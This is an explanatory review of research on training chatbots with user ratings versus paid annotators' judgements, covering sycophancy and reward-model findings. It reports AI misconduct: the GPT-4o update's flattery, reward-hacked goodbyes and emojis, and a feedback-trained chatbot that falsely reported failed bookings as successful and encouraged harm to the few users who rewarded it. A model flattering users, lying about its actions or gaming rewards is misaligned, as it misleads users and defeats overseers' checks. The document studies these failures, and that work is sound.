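Some researchers want models to follow the preferences of the people who use them. Ali and colleagues criticise Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model using a list of written principles, because fixing the principles in advance bypasses disagreement. They think this risks imposing a narrow set of values. PRISM's results partly support them, since no single model was most people's first choice.

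Supporters of published principles can reply that preference data also reflect a developer's choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a paper on making this kind of training more pluralistic, discusses how developers select evaluators, guide them and combine their judgements. Each step affects which values reach the model. Outsiders can rarely inspect these steps, but they can at least read a published principle and object to it.

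A second reply is that some preferences shouldn't be followed. Kirk and colleagues, who favour wider participation, give the example of people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Shirali and colleagues add that a single standard may be better where truth or safety matters more than personal taste. If one user wants to hear that a vaccine is dangerous and another that it is safe, giving each the answer they want will misinform at least one of them.

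The other side can answer that letting people read a policy doesn't give them a say in it. Developers could address this by having the public write the principles. PRISM's participants each wrote instructions for an ideal model, and common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. But the qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues think the task's design may be partly responsible. If the gap is real, developers could build different models for the same public depending on whether they followed people's stated principles or their choices.

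People disagree about whether a model should share their values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. They rated the importance of reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied widely.

Many researchers therefore want something in between. Zhang and colleagues want models to be able to learn diverse preferences but don't think they should follow all of them, and they mention personalisation within limits. Such personalisation suits the grieving user, whose choice between a religious and a secular answer affects hardly anyone else. Political debate is harder, because some of PRISM's participants wanted a chatbot that would argue against "woke" views and others wanted a neutral one. Giving each person the chatbot they prefer might satisfy them all, but someone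 still has to decide whether a chatbot used by a billion people should take sides at all, and users' ratings don't determine the answer.

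## Does training on users' approval produce flattery and dependence?

People sometimes like answers that are bad for them, so a chatbot trained to win their approval might learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The best-known case is an update to ChatGPT, but that update combined several changes whose effects are hard to separate.

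### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

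OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, much as Meta did with hearts in its experiments. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

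An invented example shows how this can happen. Someone plans to quit a job without savings, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward scores the honest answer 0.4 points higher, while users' ratings favour the flattering one by 0.8 points. If users' ratings have weight w, the honest answer's overall lead is

(1 − w) × (its lead on the main reward) − w × 0.8.

| Change to training | Lead on the main reward | w | Overall lead |
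|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Add users' ratings | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Weaken the main reward | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

A team that tried the two changes separately would see the honest answer win each time. With both, the flattering answer wins.

OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It wrote that each change "may have played a part" and thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account doesn't compare the model with one trained without the thumbs reward, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

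The account is clearer about why the company released the update. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ones.

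### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether users approve of conversations that could harm their judgement. They sampled more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged conversations where the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, the chatbot might confirm an unfounded suspicion, tell the user whether somebody is a good person, or decide what the user should do about a relationship.

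Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across topics, so it doesn't seem to be simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

A smaller number of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Approval was well below average in these cases. But it was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, even though some had ended relationships or taken other serious steps because of those beliefs.

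The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who regretted a message but never told Claude would not be counted. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying for training, because someone who still believes a false claim has no reason to complain about it. Waiting for that person to notice the mistake may not help.

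Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A developer who looked only at average behaviour across all subjects could easily miss the problem.

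### The missing comparison

The Claude ratings do not show that users preferred distorting answers to better ones, because each person rated only the conversation they had. Nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced reply.

Ratings alone can't show whether rewarding approval encourages distortion. Suppose 80% of ratings for conversations flagged for distortion are thumbs-up, compared with 70% overall. If balanced replies to the same people would have received 60%, rewarding approval would encourage distortion. If they would have received 90%, perhaps because people who confide in a chatbot are grateful for any thoughtful reply, it would discourage distortion. A developer could find out by randomly giving similar users either distorting or balanced answers, but deliberately giving distorting answers to vulnerable people would be hard to justify.

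Sharma and colleagues could make this comparison for a reward model because it can score many answers to the same message. They generated 3,600 conversations designed to lead a chatbot to distort its answers, and kept the 360 that did so most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then scored them, and the highest-scoring one was selected from samples of different sizes.

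Choosing from larger samples did not make distorting answers much more or less common, as it would have if the reward model had favoured or penalised them. Training with this reward model would therefore probably leave the problem roughly as it was, at least on prompts like these. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, and the model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

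### What a chatbot learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, directly tested the effect of training on user feedback. They used language models to play users who gave positive or negative feedback, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on that feedback using KTO, and repeated the process several times. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of the tests.

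Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to support harmful plans when users wanted support, and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. In another task, it had to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave worse feedback when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In a further experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved normally with everyone else. If it gave harmful answers to all of these users and nobody else, 98% of its conversations would look fine. A general test might miss the behaviour because it contains none of the cues that trigger it. The trained chatbots often scored about as well as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

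Two attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to training improved test scores but did little to stop the harmful encouragement. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

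These experiments provide stronger evidence of cause and effect than the GPT-4o case because the researchers controlled the feedback. However, they designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, sometimes in unrealistic ways. The results suggest that models can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but don't show how many real people would reward harmful behaviour.

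### Do people choose the assistant that agrees with them?

Experiments with real people can provide the comparison missing from the Claude ratings. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled assistants. All three used GPT-4o but had different instructions, so that one affirmed the person's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them.

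When asked which assistant they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer who recorded only their choices might wrongly conclude that the sycophantic assistant gave better advice.

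In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. All four did about equally well on ordinary knowledge questions. But when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

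The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one version about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The objective version also averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users a lot. Making an agreeable assistant more agreeable may therefore bring little extra approval.

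Naveed and Fain measured accuracy with factual questions but approval in discussions that had no single right answer, so their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the assistants' tone, so people may have disliked the way the objective version disagreed with them. In a second study, 198 people received feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version of the assistant they used.

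Users react differently to flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users found constant praise irritating and inefficient, or stopped trusting the model when it endorsed ideas they knew were bad. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and found it helpful. The study selected posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so it can't show how common each view is. Still, training a model on a reward that averages everyone's ratings could increase flattery for people who find it annoying and uncritical support for people who need someone to question their plans.

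### Does agreement lead to dependence?

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They assigned participants to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to a control group that used none. They asked those with an assistant to have 12 conversations about personal decisions, in situations chosen because too much agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

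People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. By the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the assistant as from those close to them. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), but they didn't spend less time with other people.

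The social effect may come from comparing other people with the assistant. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant, while the difference in the sycophantic group was 0.13 points. This narrower gap was statistically associated with lower social satisfaction, although people who felt less satisfied for other reasons might also have judged their friends less understanding.

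These small changes in attitude over three weeks don't amount to dependence. Sharma and colleagues found some severe cases of dependence in Claude conversations, in which people sought instructions for routine decisions and became distressed about losing access. But people who are already struggling may rely on a chatbot more, so the conversations can't show that Claude caused the dependence. Neither study trained a chatbot on users' approval and then measured whether people came to depend on it. The evidence that training on approval produces flattery is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it produces dependence.

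### Paid annotators also reward agreement

Defenders of user ratings can point out that paid annotators are also prone to rewarding flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites a study of existing preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Checking whether annotators agree wouldn't catch this bias, just as it wouldn't catch a shared preference for longer answers.

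Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for the same bias in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

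Reward models like these therefore score correction above agreement more often than the reverse, but they make many mistakes. Their scores also don't reflect only paid annotators' judgements, since developers may use language models to label some of the data, as they did for Skywork-Reward-V2.

Training can greatly magnify a small gap in scores, as with the religious and secular answers to the message about loss. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.2 points above correction. If the penalty for drifting from the original model has a strength of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4. The model would then agree 76% of the time. If correction scored 0.2 points higher instead, agreement would fall to about 5%. In their experiment, Shapira and colleagues picked the highest-scoring answer from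 increasingly large samples. As the samples grew, agreement became more common on questions where the reward model gave it higher scores, and less common on the others.

The strength of annotators' preferences matters as well as how often they favour agreement. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs, 55% of annotators choose the answer that agrees with the user, but in the tenth, 99% reject it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer leads by 0.20 points in each of the first nine pairs and trails by 4.60 in the last. On average it trails by 0.28 points, so light training would reduce agreement. If annotators can recognise a dangerous endorsement, their strong rejection of it could therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement. With stronger training, however, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can have more influence than the average.

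Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own questions, because someone who holds a false belief may favour an answer that confirms it. An annotator judging answers to a stranger's question has less interest in hearing that the stranger is right. If the suspicion is correct, whether raters are paid matters less than whether they wrote the prompt. Users always judge answers to their own messages, but so did PRISM's paid participants and the crowdworkers who talked to Anthropic's models.

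Separate annotators are also harder for a model to manipulate individually. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A conversation with a user, however, can contain signs that the user is likely to reward flattery. Paid annotation therefore doesn't solve the problem, but there are good reasons to expect it to be less vulnerable than user feedback.

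### Would later ratings help?

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explained that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking people later gives them time to find out whether the advice was good.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. One model was trained on ratings given straight after a conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulated purchase. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the products had it, while the other truthfully said that none did.

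The researchers then tried the models on 200 people, who had to buy products that met certain requirements. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the product was suitable, and buyers could return it.

| Model trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

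The models received nearly the same immediate ratings, even though one led to far more regret. Liang and colleagues explain that a person rating immediately has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can raise its score by making that guess too optimistic. The simulated outcome depends on the product rather than the sales pitch, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading the customer.

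*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected delayed ratings in everyday life. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate a chatbot conversation, then asked again when it detected a related email. The two ratings were 44 hours apart on average. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with both ratings and rose in eight. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy had been repealed.

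With only eight participants, the study is more a trial of the method than a reliable estimate of how opinions change. Being asked twice may also have made participants more critical, and one said the repeated questions had made them notice the chatbot's flattery. Collecting such data on a large scale would be difficult because the extension had to monitor people's browsing and email.

Later ratings are most useful when the outcome is clear, such as whether a television has the right resolution, and less useful when the chatbot has changed how someone sees the outcome. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the others and felt increasingly understood by it. A developer who asked about satisfaction after three weeks would still have rewarded sycophancy. Measuring how often people return has a similar problem,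 since people return both to useful assistants and to ones that encourage dependence.

Developers could measure outcomes outside the chat, such as satisfaction with friendships, but these are hard to use for training. A study would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on social satisfaction. The result would also reflect weeks of conversations, so developers couldn't tell which answers caused the change. Such measures seem better suited to comparing two versions of a chatbot before release than to scoring individual answers.

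### Testing and penalising sycophancy directly

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief. In the earlier example, where agreement scored 0.2 points too high, a penalty of 0.2 would keep the model's rate of agreement from rising from 30% to 76%. The penalty prevents training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

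The penalty also requires a program that can tell when the user is wrong and whether the answer endorses the mistake. If the program couldn't tell when the user is wrong, the penalty would discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The program will make errors, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them, for example by endorsing a mistaken belief too subtly to trigger the penalty. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically but didn't train a model with it.

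Testing for sycophancy before release is easier, and OpenAI said after the rollback that it was adding such tests to its release process. One score isn't enough because sycophancy takes several forms. The table shows three of the tests that Naveed and Fain gave their assistants. In the last test, each assistant was given the same conflict from opposite sides, and the figure is how often it told both people they were not in the wrong.

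| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Validated the user | Sided with both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 50.1% | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 78.4% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 94.3% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 94.3% | 62.7% |

Of the last two versions, the strongly sycophantic one was far more likely to abandon a correct answer or side with both people, but a developer who measured only validation would think the two were equally sycophantic.

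Tests also need to include the kinds of conversation the model was trained on. Williams and colleagues' chatbots often passed general tests because the harmful behaviour appeared only with certain users. A developer can look for this by giving the model the same request from people with different views and personalities and comparing the answers. Some of the Reddit users studied by Noshin and colleagues had devised similar checks. They proposed ideas they knew were bad, or pretended to be somebody else, to see whether ChatGPT's opinion changed.

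## When users and paid workers judge the same answers, do they agree, and which trains the better model?

Users and paid annotators can both reward wrong answers, so a developer choosing between them needs to know how much their judgements differ and what a model learns from each. The best early comparison comes from Meta's BlenderBot 3x (2023), for which Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers judge messages that users had already rated.

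### Two verdicts on the same messages

The messages came from BlenderBot 3's public website between August and November 2022. Users who gave a message a thumbs-down could choose a reason. Three crowdworkers then judged each of about 15,800 chatbot messages as good or bad, and the researchers took the majority view.

| What the user did | Messages judged | Crowdworkers called them good |
|---|---|---|
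| Gave a thumbs-up | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Flagged the message for another reason | 1,390 | 70.5% |
| Flagged it as nonsensical | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Flagged it as inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Flagged it as off topic | 1,495 | 38.4% |

Crowdworkers were more likely to approve of messages that users liked than ones they disliked, but they still approved of nearly half the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. By the crowdworkers' standard, a thumbs-down was much more informative than a thumbs-up. They called 82.5% of unrated messages good, so the share was only seven percentage points higher for messages with a thumbs-up, but it was 44 points lower for messages that users had marked off topic.

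These figures allow a rough estimate of overall agreement. If the judged messages were typical of their groups, crowdworkers would have called about 49% of all the messages with a thumbs-down good, and would have agreed with the user on 69.7% of all rated messages. People who judged at random, but were as lenient overall as these two groups, would agree 49.2% of the time. Agreement beyond chance was therefore

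(0.697 − 0.492) / (1 − 0.492) = 0.40.

Agreement among InstructGPT's contractors was 0.45 on a different task, so users and crowdworkers didn't disagree much more than people doing the same job. However, the majority judgment of three workers is steadier than one worker's, which should have made agreement easier here.

Hostile users explain little of the disagreement. Crowdworkers approved of 50.0% of the messages that users flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations, and 44.0% of those flagged in other conversations. Users may also have been right to flag messages that crowdworkers approved of. For example, someone going through a divorce could reasonably flag a joke about marriage that a stranger finds harmless.

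### Which judgements train a better reward model?

Xu and colleagues trained the same small language model to predict whether a message was good, using about 80,000 ratings from users, about 19,000 labels from crowdworkers, or both. They tested it on messages that three crowdworkers had all labelled the same way.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, without unreliable users | 82.0% |
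| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' labels and the filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

To find unreliable users, the researchers trained a model on part of the ratings and had it predict the rest. They dropped everyone whose ratings disagreed with the predictions too often. This can also remove people with unusual tastes, as can Cai and Li's method for finding careless users.

Per item, crowdworkers' labels were far more useful than users' ratings. A model trained on 1,931 of the labels reached 82.5% accuracy, higher than one trained on all the users' ratings. Each label usually combined three workers' judgements, so roughly 5,800 paid judgements were more useful for training than 80,000 free ones. Adding the users' ratings to those 1,931 labels raised accuracy to 83.8%, but with 7,724 labels the ratings no longer helped. The ratings are therefore most valuable to a developer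 who can afford only a few paid judgements.

### From reward model to chatbot

A more accurate reward model matters only if it produces a better chatbot. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of using the deployment log to train a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3. They used ordinary fine-tuning on good messages and Cringe loss on bad ones. Cringe loss makes each token of a bad message less likely relative to another token the model might have chosen.

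They measured the share of new answers that their main reward model classified as good. This model was trained on both groups' judgements and on public safety datasets. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the wording of the new answers overlapped with answers from members of the research lab.

| Training data added | Called good by the main reward model | Overlap with researchers' answers |
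|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Everything users wrote | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| Everything the chatbot wrote | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Chatbot messages that users had rated | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Chatbot messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Chatbot messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.76 |

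Training the chatbot to imitate users' messages made it worse, which isn't surprising, since crowdworkers had rated only 66% of those messages as good. Users' ratings helped much more when they were used to train a reward model than when they were used directly. A reward model can label the messages that nobody rated, and it reduces the effect of occasional careless ratings.

Adding the crowdworkers' judgements appears to gain only 0.9 points on the first measure, and even that gain is doubtful because the main reward model was scoring a chatbot trained on that reward model's own labels. On the second measure, which is more independent, users' ratings gained 0.26 points over no extra data, and the main reward model's labels gained 0.96.

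The final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, had 175 billion parameters and went through three rounds of this training. Both groups judged it better than its predecessor. Crowdworkers called 94.4% of its answers good, up from 85.3%. On the public website, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%. The live test covered only 957 conversations, so the fall in thumbs-down could easily be chance, but the rise in thumbs-up is probably real. Because the chatbot learned from both groups, these results don't show which group's judgements contributed more.

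Learning to write good messages didn't make the chatbot safer. In the most adversarial conversations, the small version's share of safe answers fell from 64.2% to 59.8% after training on the main reward model's labels. The researchers then taught it to change the subject when a conversation became unsafe. With a single scripted reply, it changed the subject too often, and the share of good answers fell to 39.7%. Varying the reply and adding examples of when not to use it brought that share back to 90.4%, with 99.6% of answers safe.

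Xu and colleagues also used crowdworkers' labels on users' conversations to update a separate program that blocks unsafe messages. Its score for detecting unsafe messages in those conversations rose from 51.4 to 98.4. This exaggerates the improvement, because the old program had already screened the conversations and the unsafe messages left in them were ones it had missed. Scores on three older datasets barely changed. On a fourth, which contains messages crowdworkers wrote to fool such programs, the score fell from 86.2 to 78.7, so users' conversations didn't replace the paid attacks as training data.

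### Who supplies the test labels?

The reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels beat the one trained on users' ratings by eight points, but crowdworkers had also labeled the test. If users and crowdworkers disagree about 30 of 100 messages, a reward model that predicts users perfectly will score 100% on a test labeled by users but only 70% on one labeled by crowdworkers. A model that predicts crowdworkers perfectly will get the reverse scores. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is worse at predicting the group it was trained on.

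Unanimous labels reduce this problem, because users are more likely to agree with crowdworkers about clear cases. They also make it easier to see whether training has worked. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge the same pairs of answers from Meta's character chatbots. An untrained reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator on 59.0% of pairs, and a trained one on 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the scores were 66.8% and 71.0%. But a test limited to unanimous pairs leaves out the answers people disagree about, so it can't show whose preferences a reward model follows on those.

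Later studies deal with the problem mainly by testing models on live users. This works best when someone else supplied the training judgements. If users' reactions are used for both training and testing, the test has the same bias as before, in favour of the model trained on users' judgements. Researchers mostly used language-model judges to test training on follow-up messages. These judges add a third standard, but their verdicts don't show whether the users' or the paid workers' standard is right.

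### Training on hearts

The heart-reaction experiment at Meta used both standards. Han and colleagues first checked whether their reward model could predict how users would react to a new version of the chatbot. They used it to score ten versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. But those ten versions had not been trained to win hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

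They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, and gave each at least a million live prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, while helpfulness and safety got worse by the standards annotators had set. Helpfulness fell by 0.07 and 0.25 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that an annotator would prefer the new answer to the old one about 48% and 44% of the time, respectively. Han and colleagues describe these losses as about 4% and 16%, but such percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. The losses are modest, but even the 28% gain amounts to only 280 extra hearts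 per million answers.

Users gave some of the extra hearts to goodbye messages. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart, because people often used hearts to end a conversation. Both heart-trained versions learned to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who typed gibberish. Its tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

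The way Meta combined the rewards made farewells harder to prevent. Each reward had its own prompts, so the weights applied to separate tasks rather than to one summed score. Only the hearts model scored answers to prompts in the hearts task. A pleasant goodbye to someone who had just said hello could win because its helpfulness wasn't scored. The other tasks could discourage such answers only indirectly, by training the same chatbot on different prompts. Han and colleagues suggest requiring a high helpfulness score before the hearts score counts. If only two of four candidate answers passed, the hearts model would choose between those two.

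The problem with hearts seems to be what people give them for, more than their yes-or-no format. Han and colleagues took preference pairs about helpfulness from Anthropic's crowdworkers, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labelled it good if the worker had preferred it and bad if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs, and the difference shrank with more data. Both models were trained on the same workers' judgments, so only the format differed. The hearts model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so more data of this kind would not have made it a good judge of accuracy.

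### Annotators' suggestions and users' clicks

Baidu, a Chinese search company, uses a language model to suggest what users might ask its search assistant next. In *From Prompting to Alignment*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of training this model for three tasks: suggesting follow-up questions, offering short requests for revising a piece of writing, such as "shorter", and putting a hint in the search box. They scored each version with a program trained on two weeks of clicks to estimate how often users would click.

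| Training | Follow-up questions | Writing requests | Search-box hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 0.124 | 0.183 | 0.068 |
| Annotators' examples | 0.123 | 0.228 | 0.068 |
| Annotators' examples, then pairs based on actual clicks | 0.123 | 0.230 | 0.073 |
| Annotators' examples, then pairs based on estimated click rates | 0.251 | 0.321 | 0.112 |

Annotators' examples made no real difference in two of the tasks. Min and colleagues conclude that there is a "significant discrepancy" between what annotators prefer and what users click. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they didn't ask annotators to judge suggestions that users had clicked or ignored. Annotators' examples also raised the score for writing requests by a quarter, so the two groups can't have wanted entirely different things.

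Actual clicks were not much better as training data. A user may ignore a good suggestion because they already have what they need, and a preference pair then records it as the worse one. The program's estimates average over many users, which removes much of this noise. The users' ratings of BlenderBot 3 were likewise more useful after a reward model was trained on them.

The program's estimates favoured long suggestions and near-copies of the same popular question, so the researchers had to match lengths and filter out repeats. The estimates also overstated the benefits. The program predicted that the best version would improve on the annotator-trained model by 120%, 56% and 78% in the three tasks, but the average gains in a seven-day live test were 63%, 24% and 42%. The live test measured users' clicks, so it shows that the training won more clicks, but not necessarily that the suggestions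 were more useful.

### Annotators supply the reward and users deliver the verdict

Meta's chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger provide a stricter test of paid judgements. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of them. Trained annotators compared answers by how engaging they were, and a reward model based on their choices guided the reinforcement learning. In week-long live tests with users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the chatbots and up to 19.4% in how much they used them. Training on what annotators found engaging therefore generally made the chatbots more engaging to users, although engagement can also rise when people become dependent.

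Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning. They found the predictions too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. People seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the full answer that followed, so the thumbs-up model scored long answers above clarifying questions. It could also predict ratings more accurately by recognising romantic role-play, where ratings were distributed differently, without assessing the answer. Like the hearts model, it also learned to give goodbyes high scores.

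Annotators' judgements didn't prevent reward hacking either. The reward model preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's in an unusually high 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on conversations with internal testers. Live users spent 2.9% less time or effort on the chatbots, by the team's measure of depth, and the new version overused emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

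Paid judgements also went out of date quickly. A reward model trained on choices up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in that month's batch but only 57.2% in October's, where random guessing would get 50%. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version of the model, rather than earlier versions, increased use by 10.6%. In this system, users' conversations kept the annotators' work up to date, even though users' ratings made poor rewards.

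### How published recipes divide the work

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 often rely on a language model or the user's next action to judge a model's output. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are openly published recipes for training chatbots, and Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of reward models. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests a programmer's next edit.

| System | Source of the prompts | Source of the answers | Source of the judgement |
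|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | A varied mixture | Many models | GPT-4o |
| OLMo 3 | Partly WildChat's users | Stronger and weaker models | A GPT model, or the known difference between the models |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Public datasets | Public datasets | Language models, guided by people |
| Cursor Tab | Programmers at work | Cursor's model | The same programmers |

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes how preference pairs are made for Tülu 3. Several models answer each of 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer is paired with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost about $10,000. At $20 an hour, the same money would buy 500 hours of human work, or less than seven seconds per prompt, which helps explain why developers turned to machine labelling.

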